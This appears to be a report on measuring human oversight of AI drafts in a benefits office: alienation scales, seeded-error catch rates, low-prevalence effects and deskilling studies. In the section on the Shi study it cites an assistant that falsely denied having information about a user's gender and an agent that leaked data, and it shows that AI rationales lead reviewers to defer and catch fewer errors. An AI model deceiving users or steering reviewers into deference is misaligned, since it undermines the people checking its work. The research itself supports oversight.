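When adapting the scale, it is better to replace "the policy" with the review procedure than with the AI tool. A referee can think that the tool is excellent and that checking its drafts is a waste of time, or the reverse. In the Dutch studies, people who scored low were more willing to support the policy. If the scale asked about the tool, a low score may therefore identify the referees who like it most, and they are not necessarily the ones who will look hardest for its mistakes.

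Three of the statements might change as follows:

| Part of the scale | Tummers's template | Version for referees |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic powerlessness | "In my opinion, professionals had too little power to influence the policy" | In my opinion, referees had too little power to influence the rules for reviewing AI drafts |
| Operational powerlessness | "While working with the policy, I can make my own judgments" | While reviewing AI drafts, I can make my own judgments |
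| Societal meaninglessness | "Overall, I think that the policy leads to goal 1" | Overall, I think that having referees review AI drafts leads to fewer wrong rulings |

Agreeing with the second or third statement indicates less alienation, so the scorer reverses those answers, turning a 5 into a 1 and a 4 into a 2.

The client statements are harder to adapt. One is about whether the policy helps the professional solve her clients' problems. A psychiatrist treats a patient, but a referee decides between a worker and an employer, and solving one party's problem may create one for the other. The referee could instead say whether her review gives both parties a fairer decision, but Tummers did not test that question.

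Suppose that eight referees in an invented office answer all 23 reworded statements, with these average scores:

| Part of the scale | Score (1 to 5) | What a high score would call for |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic powerlessness | 4.2 | Consulting referees before the agency renews the contract or changes the review rules |
| Tactical powerlessness | 3.6 | Letting referees help set workloads and procedures in their own office |
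| Operational powerlessness | 2.1 | Finding out what stops referees from changing a draft |
| Societal meaninglessness | 4.4 | Finding out whether reviews prevent wrong rulings, and telling referees the answer |
| Client meaninglessness | 3.6 | Asking referees which cases their review does nothing for, and why |

Tummers weights the parts equally within each dimension, then weights the two dimensions equally. Powerlessness is the average of 4.2, 3.6 and 2.1, which is 3.3. Meaninglessness is the average of 4.4 and 3.6, which is 4.0. The overall score is therefore 3.65. A plain average of all 23 answers would be 3.43, because almost two thirds of the statements (15) concern powerlessness.

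The overall score of 3.65 is the least useful number here because it doesn't show that these referees feel free to change a draft but doubt that doing so achieves anything. In the Dutch data, too, the three kinds of powerlessness were only weakly related, with correlations between .19 and .29, so a high score on one is weak evidence of a high score on the others.

No cut-off separates a high score from an acceptable one. Tummers called the Dutch professionals' average of 3.82 "quite high", but they faced an unusually unpopular policy, so their average is a poor benchmark for other work. Repeating the survey and looking for changes is more informative, although in a team of eight, one person moving from 1 to 5 raises the average by half a point.

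The referees may also be right that their work has little point. If they score high on societal meaninglessness because their corrections rarely change a ruling, a talk about the importance of human oversight would only show them that management is not listening. The agency should first find out what the reviews achieve, and change the procedure if they achieve very little.

A reworded scale still needs to be validated. Tummers intended users to replace the template words, but he tested the statements on only one policy, a payment system, and warned against generalising to others. Checking a machine's drafts is very different from that policy. Validation would begin by asking reviewers how they understand the new statements. It would then need several hundred responses. Most offices have fewer reviewers than that, so agencies might have to pool their staff. Finally, it would compare the scores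 with a measure of oversight performance, such as how many errors each reviewer catches. No version for AI review appears to have passed such tests.

The nearest validated scales don't measure whether reviewers feel powerless or see no point in the work. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) lists several, including the 25-item Attitudes Towards AI at Work scale, which covers job insecurity and anxiety about using AI, and a 16-item scale for stress caused by technology. A reviewer can feel secure in her job and comfortable with computers and still believe that her approval is a formality. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026) notes that earlier research had no validated way to measure how meaningful workers find a single task, as opposed to a whole job.

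An office can still use a reworded scale to start a conversation with its reviewers, but should not use the scores to rank them or to certify that oversight works. Tummers allows scientific use of the scale if users cite his article, and asks anyone who wants to use it commercially, such as in consultancy, to get permission first.

### What interviews and surveys have found

*Meaninglessness and Powerlessness* (2020), by Louise Jørring and Morten Hjelholt, draws on interviews with 13 Danish welfare professionals about the digitalisation of their work. The interviewees found the work less meaningful because it lacked human connection, and they experienced powerlessness as "forced ignorance". Their alienation affected their job satisfaction and how they assessed citizens' cases.

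Tummers's operational items cover freedom, tight procedures and the ability to respond to a client's needs, but not whether a caseworker knows what lies behind the information on her screen. Without that knowledge, she could have all the freedom she wants and still be unable to use it well. *Decision-supporting algorithms in the public sector* (Næsborg-Andersen, Hammerslev and Ullits) describes caseworkers who increasingly rely on algorithms that put output ahead of reasoning, though they are legally expected to explain their decisions. An adapted scale could include a statement such as "I can find out why the draft reached its conclusion".

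Thirteen interviews can show that a kind of experience exists but not how common it is, and these professionals worked with digital systems generally rather than reviewing AI drafts. Aarhus University's *New report* describes a less gloomy survey result, in which Danish social workers were divided over digital systems. A team average would hide such a split, because four reviewers who score 1 and four who score 5 have the same mean as eight who score 3. Jørring (2025), in *Automatically Prepared?*, used 25 interviews and more than 80 hours of observation in Danish employment services to study how staff cope with automatically generated representations of their clients. Their position is closer to a reviewer's, since the machine has already described the case before the human considers it.

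There is also some evidence from the workplace. Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* discusses a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers. Those whose work with AI involved a great deal of oversight reported 12 percent more mental fatigue. Some described a "fog" or a "buzzing" and had to step away from the computer before they could think clearly. People who could confidently hand repetitive tasks to the AI felt much better.

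However, fatigue differs from alienation and may even have the opposite cause. A reviewer who sees no point in checking can approve every draft without getting tired, while one who takes each draft seriously may be exhausted by noon. The survey also covered people who use AI in their work, a much broader group than those whose main job is to review its output.

Hallsworth also conjectures that AI may threaten a professional's sense of purpose more than earlier machines did. A handloom weaver who ended up watching a power loom could still judge whether the cloth was good, but a radiologist who watches an AI interpret scans has lost part of the judging as well. If so, experienced professionals would score high on meaninglessness even where the AI is very accurate. An office could check this by comparing the scores of referees who used to write every ruling with those of referees who never did.

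### Measuring the sense of agency by timing

Questionnaires rely on people to report their feelings accurately, but a referee may hesitate to tell her employer that her job seems pointless. Time estimates like those in the flight simulator experiment avoid this problem. Psychologists call the shortening of the perceived interval between an action and its outcome intentional binding, and many treat it as a sign that a person feels she caused the outcome. In *Voluntary Action and Conscious Awareness* (2002), Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras found this shortening when participants pressed a key and heard a tone a fraction of a second later. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger move involuntarily, participants perceived the movement and the tone as further apart.

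Psychologists disagree about what binding measures, so the simulator result may not show that automation makes people feel less responsible for what happens. In *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future*, Buehner (2012) found that the interval also seemed shorter when a machine caused the outcome, and concluded that binding comes from seeing one event as the cause of another, whether or not anyone intended it. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019) used virtual reality to show participants the same events with and without an action of their own, and found binding of equal size in both cases.

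If these critics are right, participants in the simulator saw a weaker causal link between their button press and the outcome. They may well have been correct, since the computer was doing more of the work. The experiment would then show that people notice when their actions matter less, but not that they felt estranged from the task or cared less about it.

The method has little use in a benefits office. It depends on the interval between an action and its result being so short that people misjudge it by milliseconds, but a claimant receives a ruling long after the referee signs it. A manager who wants to know whether referees regard the rulings as their own will learn more by asking them, preferably through someone who keeps the answers anonymous.

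### Contented reviewers who miss errors

All these measures concern how reviewers feel about the work, and none counts the errors they find. Even the willingness that Tummers measured was self-reported. If an agency consulted its referees, gave them full freedom to change drafts and convinced them that review protects claimants, they would score close to 1 on every part of the scale. They might still sign a draft that ignores a payslip, because the tool is usually right and the ruling reads well. They might also believe that they are vigilant, and only a test with known errors could show otherwise.

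Alienated reviewers can be good at finding errors. A referee who thinks the agency bought the tool to save money may read every draft hoping to find mistakes. She would score high on societal meaninglessness if she doubted that management would act on what she found. Hallsworth also warns that professionals displaced by an AI may start objecting to its output out of boredom, mischief or ill will.

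An office most needs to detect referees who approve drafts without reading them, but they may well answer the questionnaire the same way. All eight statements about meaninglessness in the template are favourable to the policy, so anyone who ticks "agree" for every one appears to find the work worthwhile. Tummers recommended adding statements worded in the other direction, and an office could add one such as "Reviewing AI drafts is a formality". Referees who see the least point in the procedure may also not return the questionnaire.

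The scores are more useful when an office also knows how well its reviewers perform. Suppose two teams leave the same share of errors uncorrected. If the first team scores high on operational powerlessness, its reviewers may be noticing errors but leaving them because changing a draft is too difficult or risky, and more authority could help. If the second team scores low on every scale, its reviewers feel free to object and believe in the work, so it is more likely that they don't notice the errors.

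## Measuring whether reviewers catch the AI's errors

An office can work out what share of errors its reviewers miss only if it knows which of the AI's drafts were wrong. The share of final decisions that are right is a simpler figure, but it reveals very little about how many errors reviewers catch. If the AI is right in 95 percent of cases, a reviewer who signs every draft unread will also be right 95 percent of the time, despite catching none of the errors.

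### Splitting accuracy into its parts

For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions that resemble the work of overseeing AI. They asked, for example, whether a household robot should refuse a task or whether an AI's last message was deceptive. Some people worked alone and others had an AI's help. At least three people answered each question in each condition, and the researchers took the most common answer as the committee's verdict.

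They then compared the committee's answers with those of an AI working alone, using four quantities:

- The catch rate is how often the committee is right on questions that the AI gets wrong.
- Its counterpart is how often the committee is right on questions that the AI gets right.
- The opportunity is the share of all questions on which the committee is right and the AI wrong, so that the human answer would correct the AI.
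- The risk is the share of all questions on which the committee is wrong and the AI right, so that the human answer would spoil a correct one.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 65.3 percent of the questions correctly, or 653 out of every 1,000. Committees without help were right on 62.5 percent, or 625. They were right on 36.7 percent of the 347 questions Sonnet got wrong, which is 127, so their other 498 correct answers were on questions Sonnet also got right. That leaves 155 questions that Sonnet got right and the committees got wrong. The opportunity was therefore 12.7 percent of all questions and the risk 15.5 percent.

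Other committees answered with a form of help called Top-N. Their catch rate was 20.6 percent and their overall accuracy 61.7 percent, which gives the following comparison:

| Out of 1,000 questions | Without help | With Top-N help |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right, AI wrong (opportunity) | 127 | 71 |
| Committee right, AI right | 498 | 546 |
| Committee right overall | 625 | 617 |
| Committee wrong, AI right (risk) | 155 | 107 |

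The help barely changed overall accuracy, but the committees that had it corrected 44 percent fewer of the AI's errors. They made up most of that loss by overturning fewer of the AI's correct answers. The same thing happened with the household robot. With Top-N help, accuracy on unsafe detailed plans fell from 89.7 to 81.2 percent, while accuracy on safe plans rose.

Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to choosing a reviewer. The unaided committees were less accurate than either Sonnet or Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model. Yet they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight sets of questions, because Gemini's errors overlapped more with Sonnet's than theirs did.

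### What kind of help the raters had

With Top-N, the model offers its three best answers, each with a short rationale, and the person chooses. Shi and colleagues tried to discourage deference by showing the answers in random order and hiding the model's confidence, but this didn't work well. On the deception questions, when the model's top answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, only 11 percent of those who picked from the list chose the right one.

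In one of these conversations, an assistant gave an answer that assumed the user was male, then claimed to have no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters called this deceptive. The Top-N list included that reading, but two of the three raters who saw the list chose the other reading. The rationales may have persuaded them, although the study did not test this separately.

The other method, iterative subtask delegation, splits a question into smaller ones. The model answers the ones it is confident about, and the person answers the rest and can edit the model's answers. The model then either splits the unresolved parts further or combines everything into a final answer for the person to review. With this help from Gemini, overall accuracy rose from 62.5 to 64.5 percent, but the catch rate for Gemini's errors fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. The method is meant to give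 people the parts that are hard for the model, but on questions about cultural knowledge the model had filled in 96 percent of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They collected the conditions in separate rounds, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. The help may also have been worse than the AI it was compared with, because on two sets of questions the models that set the benchmark could search the web and the versions that advised the raters could not. Top-N cut accuracy by 26.3 points on one of these sets, and poor advice may explain part of that drop. The raters were also paid online workers, who may defer more readily than an experienced referee. These problems make it uncertain how much the help lowered the catch rate, but the reason for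 measuring that rate separately is arithmetic and still holds.

### Where programmers' checks broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with a coding agent shows at which step errors get past a reviewer. Each participant supervised the agent on six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a silent defect in two, and visibly failed the automatic checks in two, with a comment that pointed out the fault. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

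In one task the agent wrote code to total a gym member's charges. The silent defect ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The researchers traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks with a silent defect:

| Step | Tasks that reached it |
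|---|---|
| The participant did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| The checking addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| It produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28, or 39 percent. The largest loss came between the first two steps, when people reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code. Counting checks would have shown extra checking in 92 percent of the tasks. In five tasks, the evidence was on the screen but the participant did not recognize what it meant.

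The participants' misplaced confidence barely changed after they saw the results of their first three tasks. In the second round, they fixed 51 percent of the silent defects, up from 28 percent. But their confidence still averaged 3.94 out of 5 when they missed a defect, compared with 4.22 when they fixed one.

Time spent was a better sign of whether participants caught the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on the others. That doesn't justify a minimum reading time, since people may have spent longer because they had found something to fix. Shi and colleagues also found that large increases in time did not consistently improve accuracy.

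### Running the test in an office

An employer can test reviewers with seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real outputs. Researchers have tested physicians similarly by giving them AI advice that the researchers knew was faulty.

A referee in a benefits office hears the case herself and would recognise a draft from somebody else's hearing at once, so the office has to plant the error in the draft for one of her own cases before she opens it. A small team outside the review group could confirm that the draft is correct, then remove the paragraph about a payslip or change the section of the statute it cites. The team records the change and makes sure that the altered ruling cannot go out. Where any reviewer may receive any case, the team can use old cases in which the AI made a real mistake, which is better because nobody has to imitate its errors.

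Reviewers should know that the office seeds some drafts with errors, but not which ones. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, told participants about the inserted cases because, in practice, a clinic could not deceive its radiologists. Each reviewer should record her verdict before she learns whether the draft was seeded, and whoever scores the verdict should not know whose it is.

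The reviewer should also have to name the fault. If a draft ignores a payslip and she sends it back because she dislikes its tone, she has not caught the error. The team also has to count how many correct drafts she rejects, since anyone can reach a catch rate of 100 percent by rejecting everything.

About 100 known errors are enough to estimate a team's catch rate to within 10 percentage points. If the true catch rate is *p* and the team reviews *n* independent errors, the margin of error at the 95 percent level is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The margin is widest when *p* is one half, where it is almost 20 points with 25 errors, 9.8 points with 100, and about 5 points with 400. A team that catches 60 of 100 known errors therefore probably has a true catch rate between 50 and 70 percent.

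Suppose eight referees each review ten drafts a day, and the office plants an error in one of every 20 drafts. It will reach 100 planted errors after 2,000 drafts, or 25 working days. Each referee will have seen only 12 or 13 of them, so the margin of error on an individual catch rate will be about 28 percentage points. The combined result describes the team, but the individual rates are far too rough to rank its members. To measure the change in the team's catch rate between two periods to within 10 points, the office needs about 200 errors in each period.

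The formula assumes that each error is a fresh test, so repeating the same few errors doesn't count. In the programming experiment, participants caught 75 percent of the billing defects but only 8 percent of the defects in a task about overlapping timetables. A different choice of six tasks could easily have made the overall figure of 39 percent much higher or lower. A hundred errors should therefore include dozens of different mistakes.

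Comparisons can also mislead when answers are counted differently for each group. On one set of questions, Shi and colleagues at first had about seven answers per question from unaided raters and about three from aided raters. Votes are more accurate when more people take part, so working without aid appeared better than it was. On another set, their software discarded 26 percent of the unaided answers because of how people had typed them, but almost none from one of the aided groups. An office that compares referees before and after a change in procedure should check that it counts verdicts the same way both times.

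### Why rare errors are easier to miss

A test that contains too many errors can overstate how well reviewers catch them. Psychologists have found that people who search images for a target miss it more often when it seldom appears. In one simulated baggage screening task that Chen and Howe describe, misses rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people missed 40 percent or more of targets in some experiments where at most one image in ten had a target.

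Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 results from 29 publications to find out why people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. People's ability to tell a target from its surroundings did not reliably change. They became more reluctant to report a target, so they missed more of them and usually raised fewer false alarms. The average shift toward reluctance was very large, but smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the true shift may be smaller. Professionals such as radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* offers another explanation, that people mentally disengage more often when there is rarely anything to find.

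If this carries over to reading drafts, both experiments on AI oversight probably overstate how well people would catch errors in an ordinary office. Sonnet was wrong on more than a third of the questions, and the coding agent's work was faulty in four of six tasks. By contrast, Nevada's contract allows its tool only one wrong decision in ten. A training day on which half the drafts are wrong would be even less realistic.

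It is uncertain how far this effect carries over to reviewing an AI's work. The studies Caruso and colleagues combined involved finding things in images, and in most of them 2 to 5 percent of the images contained a target. A referee who checks a ruling against a file has a slower and more varied task. She could still become reluctant to object after fifty sound drafts, for the same reason as a baggage screener after fifty harmless bags. There is a hint of this in the programming experiment, where participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the difference may be due to chance.

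### What airports learned from fake threats

Airport security has an extreme version of this problem because almost no bags contain a bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts an X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener learns afterwards that the threat was fake, and the system records the share of fakes each screener detects. Under European rules, many airports retrain screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum, and these screeners must pass a test before they screen again (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

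At the airport the researchers studied, screeners detected 88 percent of the fakes. The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images, and the screeners found 34 percent unrealistic. Some of the fake weapons appeared to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others were in places no attacker would choose, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The screeners found 65 percent of the fakes among loose items in a tray unrealistic, compared with 8 percent of those inside bags.

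Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the detection rate for fake threats probably overstates how many real threats screeners would find. They still consider it useful for comparing screeners, because those who detect more fakes also do better in a separate certification test. Similarly, catching 88 percent of seeded errors would not show that an office catches 88 percent of the AI's own errors, but a fall to 70 percent on similar seeded errors would be a reason to worry.

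Inserted targets can also make people better at finding real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search among similar letters for a T or an O, each present in 10 percent of the displays. They then added 50 displays that always contained a target and told the students afterwards where it was. When all the added targets were Ts, the students found more of the other Ts but no more of the Os, and the same held with the letters reversed. Eye tracking in a further experiment suggested that this happened because people looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often.

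An office that seeds only wrong citations may therefore train its referees to check citations while they still miss omitted documents. Its measured catch rate would rise, but the share of the AI's actual errors that referees catch might hardly change.

Researchers also disagree about whether the gain brings more false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no rise, but their participants raised almost none to begin with. Chen and Howe simulated breast screening with blurred discs as tumours and raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent. Participants found more targets but also raised more false alarms, so they seemed more willing to report a tumour but not clearly better at recognising one. The study compared this with having two people read each image, which makes the effect of the inserted cases hard to isolate. In a benefits office, more false alarms would mean that reviewers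 send back more sound rulings.

Caruso and colleagues found that people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they learned the result of every trial, probably because the result was usually that there had been nothing to find. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on the inserted targets and recommend doing so, especially after a miss. A sensible office would promptly tell a referee when she misses a seeded error, but would not send her a confirmation for each sound draft.

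Seeding can change how people review, so the office also has to decide whether to keep seeding after it has measured the catch rate. Suppose the AI is wrong in 2 percent of cases. Adding an error to one draft in 20 raises the share of faulty drafts to about 7 percent, so referees meet errors more than three times as often. If the office then stops seeding, the catch rate it measured may no longer apply. Chen and Howe report that the benefit of a short burst of frequent targets wears off within a few dozen trials. An office can avoid this problem by permanently seeding a few drafts, because referees then keep working under the conditions in which their catch rate was measured.

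### Unrepresentative, recognisable and disputed errors

The mix of seeded errors can distort the result even if each one is realistic. Suppose 80 of the 100 seeds are wrong citations, of which the referees catch 70 percent, and 20 are omitted documents, of which they catch 20 percent. The overall catch rate is 60 percent. If omissions make up 70 percent of the AI's real errors and wrong citations the other 30 percent, the referees catch only 35 percent of the real errors. The office can correct for this by reporting a catch rate for each kind of error and weighting the rates by how common each kind is among the AI's real errors.

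To do that, the office needs to know which errors the AI makes. Its own records are a poor guide because they contain only the errors that somebody noticed, which are likely to be the ones that are easier to spot. To find the others, the office has to have experienced referees decide a random sample of approved cases again from the file and the recording, without seeing the draft. This is slow, and when errors are rare it takes hundreds of cases to find a handful. But it can reveal kinds of mistakes that nobody has thought to seed, which seeding can't do.

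Reviewers can also learn to recognise planted errors. A person who edits a draft by hand may leave a change of style or a gap in the numbering, and a reviewer who spots these is detecting the editing rather than the error. Reviewers may also warn each other. The team can check whether the planted errors are recognisable by mixing drafts that contain them with drafts that contain the AI's own errors, then asking a few reviewers who are not in the test to say which is which. If they do much better than chance, the planted errors need more work.

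Some errors are hard to label. Shi and colleagues accepted only sets of questions with at least 90 percent of the labels correct, and still ran into disputes. In one case, raters seemed to have deferred to a model that called an agent's behaviour suspicious, contrary to the label. But the researchers read the transcript and found that the agent had leaked data as the model described, and that the label had probably recorded only whether the leak succeeded. Another label, which is debatable, required a household robot to refuse to slice a potato without guidance. If the office marks a sound draft as wrong, it will count a careful referee's approval as a miss.

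Whether a date is wrong has a clear answer, but whether a worker's repeated lateness amounts to misconduct may not. The office can ask two experienced referees to decide each test case separately and count only the cases on which they agree. This makes the catch rate more reliable but removes the cases where judgment matters most. If the referees disagree on 15 percent of the cases, the office should publish that figure next to the catch rate, because the test does not measure how well anyone reviews the drafts in those cases.

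## Testing whether reviewers are losing their own skill

A catch rate measures how well a referee reviews the AI's drafts, but not how well she could decide a case without them. She needs that skill when the tool fails, and she may need it to judge a draft at all. An unaided test measures the skill by having her do the task with the AI switched off. The evidence from such tests is mixed and comes mostly from doctors and programmers.

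### A fall in detection at four Polish clinics

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera, looking for precancerous growths called adenomas. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. They were part of a trial that used the tool only on some days, so doctors who regularly used AI also worked without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared 648 examinations from the days without AI with 795 from the three months before the tool arrived. They left out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after it arrived, when doctors were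 still getting used to it.

The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

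The other measures show less sign of a loss. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed almost the same (0.062 and 0.063 per examination). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes this as hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could easily have missed a change, and doctors might start to overlook small growths long before they overlook large ones.

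### Why the detection rate might have fallen

The clinics became much busier, performing 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. The number rose because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the clinics used the free capacity to shorten their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the doctors may have been more tired or had less time per patient. Budzyń and colleagues could not check this because they had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

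The patients also changed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and adenomas are much more common in older people, but the share of men rose, which should have increased the detection rate. The researchers adjusted for age only by grouping patients as under 60 or 60 and over, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some differences between the two groups of patients probably remained after the adjustments.

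The rate on days with AI is a further reason for doubt. At 25.3 percent (186 of 734), it was also lower than the 28.4 percent from before the tool arrived, though that difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload or a change in patients could lower the rate on both kinds of day. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors who worked without it in those trials had already become worse through using it.

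Some of the fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The two clinics with the highest initial rates, 29.4 and 39.7 percent, had the largest falls. Similarly, the rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent.

A comparison group of clinics without AI would have helped with most of these problems, but the study had none. The suspension of screening affected the whole country, so if those clinics had seen the same fall over the same months, the tool could hardly have been the cause.

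Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive without losing any skill. Osmani doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the image when the AI was on. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's marker might search less thoroughly even when the AI is off. Either problem harms patients, but a doctor can probably change a habit faster than she can relearn a skill.

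In a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors who use AI shift their effort to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They call this "skill reallocation" and think it is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. This is plausible, but nobody measured whether the Polish doctors got better at anything else. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry more about trainees, who might never learn to search the bowel systematically. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that clinical trials must now determine whether the effect is real.

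### Follow-up studies in Norway and Japan

Yuichi Mori also worked on a larger study in Norway. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

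| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. Three of the six experienced doctors got worse and the other three got better.

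Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies may differ because of when they tested the doctors. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any harm may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI, which would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill. That would not help an office that intends to keep its tool, because its staff will be in the same position as the Polish doctors.

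The Norwegian result also does not rule out a loss of skill. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it. Their raw figures are compatible with anything from a fall of 4.9 points to a rise of 2.7. For the less experienced doctors, an average of 17 months passed between the first and last phases, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss.

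Okumura and colleagues followed doctors in Japan for three years and found that their detection rate without AI did not decline. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura adds that the doctors with the highest detection rates may have learned something from the AI, though this is hard to separate from other influences. Okumura also cites a study by Orzeszko and colleagues, who report that using AI in initial training improved trainees' later colonoscopies.

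The Japanese doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8 percent of examinations without AI but only 0.7 percent with it. Henry and East, in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggest that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Okumura replies that the cancers were few (31 and 16) and large enough to see without help, so differences between the patients are a likelier explanation. But if Henry and East are right, doctors could miss more invasive cancers even while their overall detection rate stays stable.

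### Programmers who never learned the skill

The Polish doctors had their skill long before they used AI, but Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people who were still learning one. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at the same time. All had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and could search the web. A random half could also use an AI assistant, which would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, which tested whether they understood Trio's concepts and could read code and find errors in it.

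The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15 percent of the available points. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, reports average scores of 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer of AI code most needs. Shen and Tamkin think this is because participants without AI had more practice. The median participant in that group ran into three errors while programming and had to fix them, compared with one in the AI group.

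The average for the AI group hides a sharp split. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant:

| What participants did | Number | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
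| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69 percent, about the same as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged 33 percent. The people who relied on the AI to check their work scored lowest and took longest, which is a bad sign for reviewers who settle doubts by asking the AI whether it is sure.

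These groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked more questions and would have learned more anyway. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), which reports another experiment, also argues that the effect on skill depends on how people use AI rather than whether they have it. Shen and Tamkin gave the quiz right after the tasks, so they don't know how much either group would remember a month later.

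None of these programmers lost a skill, because none of them knew Trio beforehand. *AI as Teammate* (2026) points out that in medical training, deskilling is relatively easy to detect because earlier assessments show what the person could do. There is no such record for a skill the person never acquired. An office can compare a veteran referee with her own past results, but it has to compare a new referee with people who reached the same stage of training without the tool.

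### Results from office work and short experiments

A study of accountants suggests that office workers can lose skills too. Their firm had used an automated accounting system, which was not AI, for more than a decade. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who led the research, told Lenharo (2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*) that when the firm removed the system, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Accounting is more like the work of a benefits office than colonoscopy is, but the accountants had used their system for much longer than any study of today's AI has lasted.

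Consultants in a large trial neither gained nor lost skill from using AI. *Brainrot* (2026) describes how almost 1,000 Boston Consulting Group employees did data science tasks, and those with AI performed better. According to Shen and Tamkin, the advantage disappeared once the consultants no longer had the AI. They were not technical staff, so they had little data science skill to lose.

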